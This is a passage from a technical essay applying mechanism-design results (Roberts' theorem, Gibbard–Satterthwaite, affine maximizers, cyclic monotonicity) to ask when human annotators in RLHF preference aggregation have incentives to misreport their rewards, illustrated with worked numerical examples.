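Under the square-root rule, A beats B and B beats C, each by 0.27, but C beats A by 1.41. Whichever policy the developer picks, another one beats it. Majority vote produces the same cycle, with each win by two votes to one. Weighted sums avoid such cycles because they give every outcome a single total. Here the unweighted totals for A, B and C are 3, 4 and 5, so C wins.

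Marchant and Mishra (2015), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, study the two-outcome case and recover affine maximizers only by adding an independence condition that truthfulness does not imply. A developer deciding only whether to release a new model therefore has a much wider choice of truthful rules than one choosing among three candidate models.

### Where the other conditions matter

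The proof relies most heavily on unrestricted valuations. It repeatedly makes some outcomes nearly worthless while freely setting the differences in value between the others, which is impossible if annotators care about only part of the outcome. Carbajal and colleagues give an example with three people who may each receive one unit of a good. In a version with AI, three hospitals share a model, and each can have its own feature and does not care about the others' features. A hospital gets its feature if its value for that feature exceeds the sum of the other two hospitals' values minus 10, and it then pays that amount.

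If all three hospitals value their features at 9, the price is 8 and they all get them. If all three value them at 11, the price is 12 and none of them do. The rule is truthful because no hospital can influence its own price, but it is perverse because this rise in everyone's value takes all the features away. No affine maximizer behaves like this. The eight possible outcomes are enough for Roberts' theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply because a hospital must give the same value to every outcome that includes its feature, and the proof needs to make some of those outcomes worthless and not others.

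The theorem can also fail when valuations are bounded. Mishra and Sen describe an example by the economists Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu with two annotators, three outcomes X, Y and Z, and values between 0 and 1. If annotator 1 values Z at least 0.5 more than Y, Z wins. Otherwise, the rule subtracts 1.5 from X's total value and picks the outcome with the largest total.

Suppose Y is worth 0.1 to annotator 1 and 0.9 to annotator 2, while Z is worth 0.65 and 0.1. Z wins even though its values sum to only 0.75 and Y's sum to 1. Annotator 2 cannot change this by reporting different values. Annotator 1 pays 0.5 more for Z than for Y, which is worthwhile because annotator 1 values Z by 0.55 more. If that difference were below 0.5, annotator 1 would have no reason to exaggerate it, because the extra payment would exceed the gain. With values capped at 1, X can never win in the cases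 where the automatic win for Z matters, so the argument from a third outcome does not apply.

The theorem also holds under some restrictions on how annotators can value outcomes. Carbajal and colleagues prove it for five or more outcomes when every annotator considers at least two of them worthless and can value the rest at any positive amounts. The proof needs only enough freedom in these values to raise any two or three outcomes above the rest and choose any differences in value between them.

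The prices cancel in the first step because utility is quasi-linear, which makes a dollar worth the same to an annotator whichever outcome wins. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, show that it can be enough to make the weaker assumption that the extra amount an annotator would pay for a rather than b does not depend on the price of b. Their version covers only mechanisms that never pay annotators and never leave them worse off than getting their worst outcome for free.

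The first step also requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, because it changes one annotator's report at a time while the others' reports are arbitrary. If honesty were best only on average, given what an annotator expects the others to report, the inequalities would also hold only on average. Determinism ensures that each set of reports has a single winner. A random dictatorship is truthful and can give several annotators a chance to decide. No single set of weights reproduces this, although each possible draw is an ordinary dictatorship and fits the formula. Having finitely many outcomes guarantees that one of them has the largest total, and Carbajal and colleagues extend the theorem to some infinite sets of outcomes with continuous valuations.

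### Affine does not mean utilitarian

Summaries of the theorem often leave out the bonuses. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009), in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, for example, describe it as showing that truthful rules maximize weighted social welfare. This makes the theorem sound more like an argument for utilitarianism than it is. In the running example, different affine maximizers can make any of the three policies win:

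| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11 | 11 | 14 | C |
| Weights 2, 1 and 1 | 20 | 11 | 19 | A |
| Equal weights, bonus of 4 for B | 11 | 15 | 14 | B |
| Annotator 2 decides alone | 0 | 8 | 5 | B |

All four rules are truthful with the right payments, but not all are weighted-utilitarian. A *weighted-utilitarian* rule is an affine maximizer whose bonuses are all equal, so only the weighted sum of values determines the outcome. This excludes the third rule in the table but not the dictatorship, which gives two of the three annotators a weight of zero. Ma and colleagues also describe dictatorships in which the dictator pays a fixed price for each outcome. These are also affine maximizers, with the prices as negative bonuses. If annotator 1 decides alone but has to pay 5 for A and nothing for B or C, A is worth only 4 to annotator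 1 after the payment, so annotator 1 picks C.

Mishra and Sen show that neutrality removes the bonuses. A rule is *neutral* if it treats all outcomes alike, so that swapping everyone's values for two outcomes also swaps how the rule treats them. If every annotator values every outcome at zero, neutrality gives no basis for favouring any of them, but an affine maximizer with unequal bonuses would pick the one with the largest bonus. A neutral rule that meets Roberts' conditions must therefore be weighted-utilitarian. Mishra and Sen prove that this holds even if each annotator's values all lie in the same limited range, such as 0 to 1. The rule with X, Y and Z is not a counterexample, because it penalizes X and favours Z over Y and so is not neutral.

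Neutrality does not restrict the weights. To restrict them, Mishra and Sen add *anonymity*, which requires that the outcome stay the same if annotators trade reports. The weights must then be equal, which leaves only the unweighted sum.

Neutrality seems reasonable when the decision-maker has no preference of their own, which may well be true of the city planner in Mishra and Sen's example, who chooses between an opera house, a school and a park. A developer choosing between finished models often does have a preference, since some models cost more to run or do worse on safety tests. Carbajal and colleagues interpret the bonuses as a way to include such concerns, along with effects on outsiders and future generations. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same form when the outcomes are policies, because it depends on the policy and not on what annotators report. But if valuations can be arbitrarily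 large, annotators who want an unsafe model badly enough can outweigh any fixed penalty, so the developer can rule the model out only by removing it from the candidates.

A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 also leads to weighted sums, but it does not concern lying. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members rank lotteries over outcomes in accordance with the axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. This is because the expected utility of a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, for the group as well as for each member, and a function that turns the members' utilities into the group's can preserve these averages only if it is linear. If the group must also prefer whatever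 all its members prefer, the weights can be non-negative.

Harsanyi takes everyone's utilities as known and uses no payments. His theorem gives a reason to want a weighted sum, whereas Roberts' shows which rules a developer can use if annotators must have no incentive to lie. Only Roberts' theorem allows a rule to give an option a bonus. A rule that gives B a bonus of 4 picks B when all annotators are indifferent, which violates Harsanyi's condition.

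The gap is narrower for neutral rules. Mishra and Sen show that a truthful neutral rule ranks lists of the annotators' values, and ranks one list above another whenever every annotator's value is higher in it. This Pareto condition is much like those assumed in Harsanyi's theorem, but Mishra and Sen derive it from truthfulness and neutrality.

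## Checking the money condition

Roberts' theorem lists the rules that a developer could make truthful with suitable payments. Before applying it to a pipeline, the developer has to check that payments depend on what annotators report and that an annotator's utility is valuation minus payment. Most pipelines fail the first check. Others could charge annotators but collect only comparisons, which leave out the money amounts the rule needs.

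### Without payments, only a dictatorship is truthful

Annotators usually earn a flat wage or nothing at all, so their reports affect only the outcome. The result that applies here is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It has four conditions:

1. At least three outcomes are attainable.
2. An annotator may have any ranking of the outcomes.
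3. The rule is deterministic.
4. No annotator can ever gain by misreporting.

Any such rule is a dictatorship: the same annotator's favourite among the attainable outcomes always wins, whatever the others report.

Asking people for scores instead of rankings does not avoid the impossibility. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that whenever people's actions determine the outcome without chance, somebody's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do, unless one person decides or at most two outcomes are possible. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, also notes that the impossibility remains when preferences include how strongly people hold them.

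Price lists help explain why, since the winner must be each annotator's best choice at that annotator's prices. Without money, each outcome is either free or unavailable to an annotator. In the example with three candidate policies, annotator 1 likes A best, annotator 2 likes B best and annotator 3 likes C best, so if everything is free, no policy is the best choice for all three. In *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes describe how a dictatorship avoids this conflict: the dictator can have any outcome for free, and everyone else can have only the dictator's favourite. With money, intermediate prices such as 9 for A and 2 for C let an annotator influence the decision without controlling it.

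The payment formula for affine maximizers leads to the same conclusion. A rule that is truthful without payments is also truthful with payments of zero, so if valuations are unrestricted, it must be an affine maximizer. An annotator's payment then depends on the outcome only through the others' weighted total for the winning outcome plus that outcome's bonus. For the payment to always be zero, this sum must be the same for every outcome the annotator could bring about, whatever the others report. That is impossible if anyone else has a positive weight, so only one annotator counts. The bonuses must also be equal, since otherwise this dictator would have to pay the difference. Nehama, following Roberts, obtains the dictatorship result as a corollary in this way.

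Money therefore widens the set of truthful rules from dictatorships to rules with any choice of weights and bonuses. The two theorems are compatible because, as *Mechanisms with Payments* points out, Gibbard and Satterthwaite assume that people can have any preferences over the alternatives. That assumption fails when an alternative includes a payment, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same policy.

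Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by turning every voting problem into a training problem with the same preference orders. A truthful, non-dictatorial training method would then give a truthful, non-dictatorial voting rule, and no such rule exists for three or more alternatives. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled training can be truthful when annotators answer without noise. This is consistent with the theorem because their setting fails two of its conditions. Their annotators have linear rewards, and their model chooses at random with fitted probabilities. A developer who wants truthful training without payments or a dictator has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

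### Adding up rewards without payments

Sun and colleagues show that lying is the normal case when training maximizes total value, though theorems about all possible preferences can make it look rare. In their model, each group reports a reward model with no negative rewards, scaled so that either the highest reward is 1 or all rewards sum to 1. The developer maximizes the weighted sum of the groups' valuations minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and charges the groups nothing. They assume the trained policy gives every response a positive probability.

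Their first theorem shows that a group can always gain by lying, whatever the others report, if it values responses differently but considers none of them worthless. If the highest reward must be 1, the group can understate the reward of its worst response. That response then becomes less likely and all the others more likely, so the group's average reward rises. If the rewards must sum to 1, the group also overstates the reward of its best response by the same amount. Only a group that values all responses equally has nothing to gain, because it does not care which policy it gets.

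A group that already gives its worst response a reward of zero cannot go any lower. By the second theorem, it can usually still gain by misreporting a response in the middle of its ranking. With a KL penalty, the theorem's condition simplifies to comparing the response's true reward with the average reward under the trained policy. Overstating a response's reward takes probability from all the others in proportion to how likely they are, so the group gains by overstating a response that is better than average and understating one that is worse. When the highest reward is 1, the group can therefore gain whenever it values some response strictly between 0 and 1, unless that value equals the average. Sun and colleagues consider their condition highly likely to hold.

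Suppose two groups train a model that can give a brief, a detailed or a useless answer. Group 1 values these at 1, 0.5 and 0, and group 2 at 0.5, 1 and 0. The starting policy gives all three the same probability, and the KL penalty has strength τ = 0.5. Each group can lie by reporting that its second choice is worth 0.

| | Both honest | Only group 1 lies | Both lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 48.8% | 70.5% | 46.8% |
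| Detailed answer | 48.8% | 25.9% | 46.8% |
| Useless answer | 2.4% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Value to group 2 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Each group does better by lying, whether or not the other lies. But if both lie, both end up worse off than if they had both been honest, and they get the useless answer more than twice as often.

A group that values every response at either 0 or 1 is an exception. With a KL penalty and a highest reward of 1, it cannot gain by exaggerating because its honest report is already as extreme as possible. Annotators who judge responses only as acceptable or unacceptable may be such a group.

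The first theorem holds whatever the other groups report, including when they all report that they are indifferent. The remaining group is then in effect a dictator, but it still gains by lying because the training objective includes a penalty that the group does not care about. In Roberts' formula, the penalty acts as a set of unequal bonuses, and a dictator facing unequal bonuses is honest only if they have to pay the difference. So even a developer who trains on just one annotator's rewards with a KL penalty gives that annotator a reason to exaggerate.

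Sun and colleagues tested two simple lies in experiments with Llama 2 7B, an open language model. In one experiment, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and another wanted humorous ones. In the other, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. To save computing, the developer chose from a fixed set of blends of models trained on the separate rewards. A group could overstate its size or subtract part of the other group's reward from its own. Without payments, both lies gave the lying group a model it valued more.

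Without payments, then, truthfulness does not force a developer to use a weighted sum over several annotators, and it rules one out when valuations are unrestricted and outcomes are deterministic.

Paying a bonus for good work does not change this. Rawat describes payment schemes that elicit honest subjective answers when nobody can check them, such as output agreement, which rewards annotators whose answers match. These schemes can make a careless annotator try harder. But in the example with three policies, annotator 1 gains 4 by making A win, so losing a bonus of 1 would not stop them from lying. A payment that keeps an annotator honest however much they have at stake must depend on how much their report harms the others.

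A pipeline can also tie payments to reports without meeting the conditions of Roberts' theorem. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) defines a mechanism as truthful if honest feedback earns a worker more long-term influence or payment than misreporting does. This is a sensible goal for a platform with many paid workers, but the definition omits how much a worker values the finished model. We need that valuation to apply Roberts' theorem and to determine whether a worker with a stake in the model would lie.

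### When an extra dollar can cost more

Even if the developer does charge annotators for their influence, as a provider might when several hospitals share the cost of a model, Roberts' theorem still needs quasi-linear utility, which can fail for ordinary reasons. Ma, Meir and Parkes mention budget limits, payments whose timing depends on the chosen alternative, and fines for failing to follow through on a commitment, where the size of the fine affects how likely people are to have to pay it. Quasi-linearity can also fail because a large charge reduces a person's wealth and makes each further dollar harder to spare.

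Take annotator 1 in the three-policy example to be a hospital that values A at 9, B at 0 and C at 5. It has 4 in cash and must borrow anything beyond that, so each further unit it pays costs it 2. The amount it would pay to get A instead of C now depends on the price of C:

| Price of C | Most the hospital would pay for A | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

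No single set of numbers describes these preferences, so the usual payments no longer guarantee that honest reporting is best. The hospital could report its *willingness to pay* for each policy, meaning the most it would pay rather than get its worst policy for free. This is 6.5 for A, 0 for B and 4.5 for C. Suppose the other annotators' values add up to 6.5 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C. Then C wins with 13.5 to A's 13, and the hospital pays 2 and is left with 3. If it instead reports 8 for A, A wins at a price of 4.5. Because of the borrowing, this costs the hospital 5 and leaves it with 4, so it does better by lying.

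Reporting the plain values of 9, 0 and 5 would work here but not at other prices. If the others valued A at only 5.5 in total, A would still win, at a price of 5.5. The hospital would be left with 2, instead of the 3 it would have had under C.

Ma and colleagues call a utility *parallel* if differences like those in the table do not change with the price. Quasi-linear utilities are parallel, and so are some utilities in which an extra dollar hurts more when a hospital is worse off overall, as long as it hurts equally at the same level of utility under every policy. Their version of Roberts' theorem covers all parallel utilities. With at least three outcomes and unrestricted willingness to pay, a truthful deterministic rule that can select every outcome must pick the one with the largest weighted sum of willingness to pay plus a fixed bonus. It also requires *participation* (no honest annotator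 ends up worse off than if they got their worst outcome for free) and *no subsidy* (the mechanism never pays annotators).

Ma and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, even a small departure from parallel utilities leaves fixed-price dictatorships as the only truthful rules. In these rules, one annotator picks a favourite at prices that the developer sets in advance. The result holds if any annotator could have any quasi-linear utility and all but one of them could also have a single utility that is not parallel, such as the borrowing hospital's.

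A truthful rule must work for every utility that an annotator might have, so it does not matter whether anyone actually has to borrow. When all the utilities are parallel, the rule must be an affine maximizer, which determines everyone's prices. If two annotators have positive weight and one is a hospital that has to borrow, any list of prices for the other will sometimes leave no outcome that is best for both.

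If the developer is sure that at least two annotators have parallel utilities, the rule can be truthful by giving positive weights to those annotators and ignoring everyone else. But if only two of ten hospitals have ample cash, the other eight would have no say.

Dropping the participation or no-subsidy condition can also allow more rules. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, adding 1 to all of one person's payments makes a weighted rule truthful again, though it can leave that person worse off than getting their worst outcome for free. But they also prove a dictatorship result that needs neither condition. In this version, each annotator loses utility at one of two constant rates per dollar paid, and the rate may differ between outcomes. Paying a dollar might lower a hospital's utility by 1 unit under one policy and by 1.01 under another that requires it to hire staff. If all combinations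 of values and rates are possible, only fixed-price dictatorships are truthful, even if the two rates are almost equal and the developer knows both.

Some annotators may refuse to put a price on an outcome. Ma and colleagues assume that everyone would rather have their worst outcome for free than pay some sufficiently large amount for a better one. A hospital that considers a policy unacceptable at any price violates this assumption and cannot express its objection in a finite report.

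These results are less damaging for many pipelines than they sound, because they concern rules that must work for every possible utility. Nehama shows that the usual characterization still holds if utility is quasi-linear only above some threshold, provided payments never push an honest annotator below it. If the hospital had 10 in cash instead of 4, it would never need to borrow for a price worth paying, since even A is worth only 9 to it. Its preferences among worse deals would then be irrelevant. So budgets matter much less when charges are small relative to what annotators can easily afford.

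### Comparisons without a money scale

Even if annotators have ample cash and the developer can charge them, most preference data, such as rankings, contain no amounts of money. In the three-policy example, annotator 1 ranks A above C and C above B. If annotator 1 valued A at 13 instead of 9, this ranking would stay the same, but the total for A would rise to 15, above C's 14. A developer who sees only rankings therefore cannot tell which policy has the largest total.

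Payments cannot make up for this. Suppose annotator 1 can get A at a price of 9 or C at a price of 2. If annotator 1 values A at 9 and C at 5, they would rather have C at these prices, but if they value A at 13, they would rather have A. Both versions of annotator 1 send the same ranking and get the same policy, so one of them would gain by sending a different ranking. The only way to prevent this is to charge each annotator the same price for every outcome they can bring about. But then the payments don't affect what annotators report, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. With unrestricted valuations and at least three outcomes, a deterministic rule that uses only rankings is truthful only if it is a dictatorship, with or without payments.

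The Borda count, which developers implement when they fit one reward to everyone's comparisons, is such a rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Red would still win even if those three would each pay 100 for blue and the other two cared only a little. No payments can make this rule truthful for all valuations.

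Noisy comparisons contain more information, because people choose more consistently when they care more. But the Bradley–Terry model does not measure that strength in money. Suppose vᵢ is annotator i's valuation in dollars and βᵢ is how strongly a difference of one dollar affects their choices. Then

P(annotator i prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵢ(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)))).

The data determine only the product of βᵢ and the difference in value. An annotator with βᵢ = 1 who values x at $2 more than y will choose x 88% of the time, and so will an annotator with βᵢ = 0.1 who values x at $20 more. The fitted reward difference is 2 in both cases, and more comparisons of the same kind will not distinguish the two annotators.

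Comparisons do not fix the level of rewards either, but this is harmless. Adding the same amount to an annotator's values for all outcomes changes neither the winner nor the payments under the Clarke pivot rule. The missing scale is a real problem, because a developer who fits each annotator separately and adds up the rewards is maximizing

β₁v₁(a) + … + βₙvₙ(a).

This is a weighted sum of dollar values, but the developer didn't set the weights, which measure how consistently annotators choose. An annotator who compares responses carefully counts for more than a hesitant one with the same amount at stake. Annotators can also increase their own weight by always choosing the response they prefer.

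The developer also needs the scale to set the charges. Suppose the three-policy table shows fitted rewards, and one unit is worth $3 to annotator 1. Annotator 1 then gains four units, or $12, if A wins instead of C. The Clarke pivot rule charges seven units more for A than for C. If the developer assumes that a unit is worth $1, the extra charge is only $7, so annotator 1 still profits by lying. At the correct rate, the extra charge would be $21, which is more than the gain. The developer could learn that rate by asking annotator 1 to compare policies with prices attached, such as A with a charge of $3 against C for free.

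A common shortcut is to give all annotators the same range. Sun and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their experiments to run from 0 to 1 because different reward models produced numbers on different scales. Rescaling treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to everyone. Suppose one hospital would pay $90 to get policy A instead of C, and two would each pay $10 to get C instead of A. The sum of dollar values favours A by $70, but if each hospital's values for these two policies are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, C wins by 2 to 1. Sun and colleagues leave for future work the case in which groups provide only comparisons.

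Although quasi-linear utility makes utilities comparable across people, Nehama argues that truthful payments do not rely on such comparisons. Each annotator only has to trade outcomes against something the developer can charge on a continuous scale, and the developer could even charge different annotators in different currencies. This seems right about incentives, because annotators compare the charge only with their own gain. But the developer then has to use the weights to convert between the scales. If one hospital reports its values in cents instead of dollars, the developer must divide its weight by 100 to keep the same rule. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the developer has chosen a unit for each annotator. If the developer chooses dollars for everyone, a wealthy hospital gets more influence than a poor clinic that needs the feature just as badly but can pay less for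 it.

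## Checking the outcome condition: continuous and randomized policies

A pipeline that passes both money checks must also have finitely many outcomes for Roberts' theorem to apply, but training can produce any of infinitely many policies. If a chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt, a policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible policies fill a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same response, and every other point is a mixture.

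How annotators value mixtures matters more than the number of outcomes. If annotators care only about the average reward, the theorem no longer holds, and a developer can use truthful rules that do not maximize any weighted sum.

### The theorem survives infinitely many outcomes

Suppose a developer sets a chatbot's caution on a scale from 0 to 1. One annotator values each setting below 1 at its numerical value, so 0.9 is worth 0.9, but considers 1 worthless. No setting is best for this annotator, because for any setting below 1 there is always a better one between it and 1. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky point out that with infinitely many outcomes and unrestricted valuations, the largest weighted total may not exist, which makes Roberts' theorem vacuous.

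Carbajal and colleagues therefore consider continuous valuations, which never jump, on a compact metric space. Such a space is roughly a bounded set of outcomes that includes its edges, with a distance between any two outcomes. The caution scale and the triangle of policies both qualify, and a continuous valuation on a compact metric space always has a highest value.

Restricting valuations can by itself make the theorem fail, as it did for the three hospitals that each cared only about their own feature. Carbajal and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if the remaining valuations are varied enough to satisfy two conditions.

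*Elevation of pairs* applies whenever one possible valuation, v′, gives outcome x a larger lead over outcome y than another possible valuation, v, does. It requires a third possible valuation that puts x further ahead of every other outcome than v does, and y further ahead of every other outcome than v′ does. The proof of Roberts' theorem uses such a valuation to make all but two outcomes nearly worthless.

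*Flexibility* means that x's lead over y can be any size while both gain on the other outcomes. This is not fully possible with continuous valuations, because an annotator who values y highly must also place a high value on outcomes very close to y. The condition therefore does not require x to gain on outcomes near y, or y to gain on outcomes near x. The proof also relies on a similar requirement for three outcomes at once to show that the boundaries between winning regions are straight.

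On the caution scale, a valuation with narrow peaks at 0.2 and 0.7 singles out those two settings. Therefore, if annotators can have any continuous valuation of caution, every truthful rule with at least three attainable settings must be an affine maximizer.

More precisely, it must be a *lexicographic* affine maximizer. The weighted sum and the bonuses decide first, and annotators with weight zero may then settle ties. If their reports can lead to only two of the tied outcomes, any truthful two-outcome rule works, such as majority vote. If they can lead to three or more, the tie-breaking rule must be an affine maximizer with its own weights and bonuses, and the same conditions apply to any ties that remain. For example, annotator 1 might decide alone but be indifferent between policies A, B and C. The developer could then add up the values of annotators 2 and 3, giving totals of 2 for A,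 11 for B and 9 for C, and pick B. These further rounds are unnecessary if every annotator can bring about any outcome, whatever the others report, because all the weights are then positive.

### Average rewards rule out most valuations

Carbajal and colleagues also prove their theorem for piecewise linear valuations. If annotators could have any continuous, piecewise linear valuation over the triangle of policies, truthful rules would again have to be affine maximizers. But an annotator who values a policy by its average reward has a linear valuation, so with three responses, three numbers determine the value of every policy.

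In the running example, the developer could deploy an even mixture of policies A and C by tossing a coin at the start of each conversation. Annotator 1 values A at 9 and C at 5, and therefore values the mixture at 7. Because the value of an even mixture is always the average of the values of its two policies, it can never rise relative to both at once, and the mixture can never be an annotator's only favourite. Elevation of pairs therefore fails, and so does the step in the proof that raises one outcome above all the others.

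The theorem can still apply when chatbots' responses are random. If the developer chooses among three finished chatbots and never mixes them, it applies as long as no chatbot's response probabilities are a weighted sum of the other two's. Annotators with unrestricted rewards can then assign any three values to the chatbots. The theorem no longer applies when the aggregation can also select mixtures of the chatbots.

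Unrestricted rewards do not guarantee unrestricted valuations of policies, though the two are easy to confuse. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024), which treats a policy as the outcome, cites Roberts' theorem to support restricting attention to affine maximizers, and gives the theorem's conditions as arbitrary rewards and at least three outcomes. The paper claims only that the theorem covers some cases in its setting, and the theorem does cover a single choice among three actions without mixing. If a rule can select mixed policies, however, arbitrary rewards are not enough for the theorem to apply.

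### What truthfulness requires of a policy

Losing the theorem does not make every rule truthful. To see what truthfulness still requires, take one annotator and hold the others' reports fixed. Let r be the annotator's list of rewards, one for each response, and let π(r) and p(r) be the policy and payment that result from reporting r. The average reward is π(r)·r, which means multiplying each response's probability by its reward and adding up. An honest annotator's utility is

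U(r) = π(r)·r − p(r).

Now suppose the true rewards are s, but the annotator reports r. The utility is then π(r)·s − p(r), which equals U(r) + π(r)·(s − r). Honesty is always best exactly when

U(s) ≥ U(r) + π(r)·(s − r) for all r and s.

As s varies, the right-hand side forms a flat surface that touches U at r and, by the inequality, never rises above U. A function with such a surface at every point is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, and the slope of the surface, here π(r), is a *subgradient* of the function at that point. Where the function is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient, but at a kink there are several.

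A rule is therefore truthful exactly when, for each annotator and any reports by the others, the chosen policy is a subgradient of a convex function U of that annotator's rewards. The payment is then p(r) = π(r)·r − U(r). *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) credits the single-person version to a 1987 paper by Jean-Charles Rochet. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves a more general version and extends it to several people by fixing the others' reports, as here. This version covers lotteries because a lottery's average reward is linear in the rewards.

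In the running example with equal weights, annotator 1 faces prices of 9 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. If r now lists the values of the three policies, then

U(r) = the largest of r(A) − 9, r(B) and r(C) − 2.

This function has three linear pieces. At annotator 1's true values of 9, 0 and 5, the term for C is the largest, so U is 3 and its slope is (0, 0, 1), which means the policy chooses C with certainty. A smooth convex function has slopes between these extremes, which correspond to mixed policies.

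A developer can also test a rule without finding payments first. Take any sequence of reward lists r₁, r₂, …, rₖ that returns to r₁ at the end, write down the inequality for each step and add them. The utilities cancel and leave

π(r₁)·(r₂ − r₁) + π(r₂)·(r₃ − r₂) + … + π(rₖ)·(r₁ − rₖ) ≤ 0.

This condition is called *cyclic monotonicity*, and suitable payments exist exactly when it holds for every such sequence. For two reward lists r and s, it requires that (π(s) − π(r))·(s − r) ≥ 0. So if an annotator raises the reward of only one response, that response cannot become less likely.

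The two-list test is enough to rule out maximizing the value of the worst-off annotator, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do. Suppose annotator 2 values response x at 1 and response y at 3. If annotator 1 values them at 1 and 0, the best policy always gives x, which is worth 1 to both. If annotator 1 values them at 5 and 3, the best policy always gives y, which is worth 3 to both. Annotator 1's preference for x over y has grown from 1 to 2, but the policy has switched to y. The test gives −4 + 3 = −1, so no payments can make this rule truthful when rewards can have any level. Sun and colleagues note that payments for affine maximizers do not fit MaxMin-RLHF, because its objective is not a sum. They also note that cyclic monotonicity is hard to check for training rules in general.

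### A truthful coin toss

Maximizing the worst-off annotator's value fails the test, but other rules pass it without being affine maximizers. In the running example, equal weights make C win, while weights of 2, 1 and 1 make A win. Suppose the developer collects the reports and then tosses a fair coin to choose between these weights. With honest reports, the resulting policy is half A and half C.

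Each annotator pays what the selected rule requires. Annotator 1 pays 2 for C in one case and 4.5 for A in the other, for a net gain of 3 or 4.5, an average of 3.75. The false report (13, 0, 0) makes A win in both cases, at prices of 9 and 4.5, and lowers the average net gain to 2.25. No other false report can help either, because truthful reporting is best under each set of weights.

An annotator who knew how the coin had landed would still have no reason to lie. Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009), in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, call such a rule *universally truthful*. They also define a weaker property, *truthfulness in expectation*, which requires only that honesty is best on average over the rule's random choices. The coin toss satisfies both properties. It also meets the convexity condition, because annotator 1's average utility is the average of two convex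 functions, which is convex.

No other choice of weights and bonuses would turn the coin toss into an affine maximizer over lotteries. As Dobzinski and Dughmi define it, such a rule picks, from a fixed set of lotteries, the lottery with the largest expected weighted sum plus its own bonus. The rule therefore uses the reports only through one weighted total for each policy, whereas the coin toss uses two, one counting annotator 1 once and the other counting annotator 1 twice.

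To check that no single set of weights gives the same results, suppose that everyone considers B terrible and annotator 3 is indifferent between A and C. Then A is certain to win only if it wins under both sets of weights. For this to happen, annotator 2's lead for A over C must exceed the value in the table. A negative lead means that the annotator prefers C.

| Annotator 1's lead for A over C | 4 | 0 | −4 |
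|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2's threshold with equal weights | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Annotator 2's threshold with weights 2, 1 and 1 | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| Annotator 2's threshold for A to be certain | −4 | 0 | 8 |

An affine maximizer chooses A with certainty once A's weighted lead passes a fixed number, so equal changes in annotator 1's lead must shift annotator 2's threshold by equal amounts. Here the threshold rises by 4 in the first step and by 8 in the second. When annotator 1 favours A, each unit of their preference offsets one unit of annotator 2's, but when they favour C, it offsets two. The boundary of the region where A is certain therefore bends, whereas an affine maximizer's boundary is flat.

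The same construction works with a biased coin, more than two sets of weights, or different bonuses in each branch. Random dictatorship is the extreme case in which each branch gives one annotator all the weight.

If valuations of the three policies are unrestricted and all three can win in each branch of the coin flip, the coin only mixes rules that fit Roberts' formula. But a branch can also have just two attainable outcomes. For example, the developer could draw two of the three policies at random and compare them by adding the square roots of the annotators' leads. With suitable payments, this comparison is truthful for two outcomes, but no branch of the resulting rule is an affine maximizer. In the running example, C beats A, C beats B, and B beats A, so C wins with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third.

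Both constructions assume that annotators value a mixture at the average value of its components, which may be false. Suppose annotator 1 runs a hospital where staff need consistent answers, so an even mixture of A and C is worth nothing to the hospital. If the developer tosses the coin separately for each conversation, the hospital gets this mixture when it reports honestly and pays an average of 3.25, for a net loss of 3.25. If it reports (13, 0, 0) instead, it always gets A, which is worth 9, and pays an average of 6.75, so it gains 2.25 by lying.

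If annotators can have any continuous valuation over policies, including one that penalizes inconsistency, the theorem of Carbajal and colleagues applies and only affine maximizers are truthful. For people who do not judge lotteries by their average, Frongillo and Kash treat each lottery as a separate outcome, which removes the assumption that valuations are linear in probabilities. The developer can avoid the hospital's problem by tossing the coin once before release, so that the hospital consistently receives either A or C. A rare but very harmful response does not by itself make valuations nonlinear, since an annotator can give that response a very low reward.

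### The KL penalty as a fixed bonus

The most common way to combine separate reward models still produces an affine maximizer. Training on a weighted sum of rewards under a KL penalty looks for the policy π with the largest value of

w₁v₁(π) + … + wₙvₙ(π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and vᵢ(π) is annotator i's average reward. This is Roberts' formula with policies as outcomes and a bonus of c(π) = −τ × KL(π ‖ π₀). The starting policy has a bonus of zero, and every other policy has a negative one. If π₀ gives three responses equal probability and τ = 0.5, a policy that always gives the same response has a bonus of about −0.55. Because the bonuses differ, the rule is not weighted-utilitarian, even when all annotators have equal weights.

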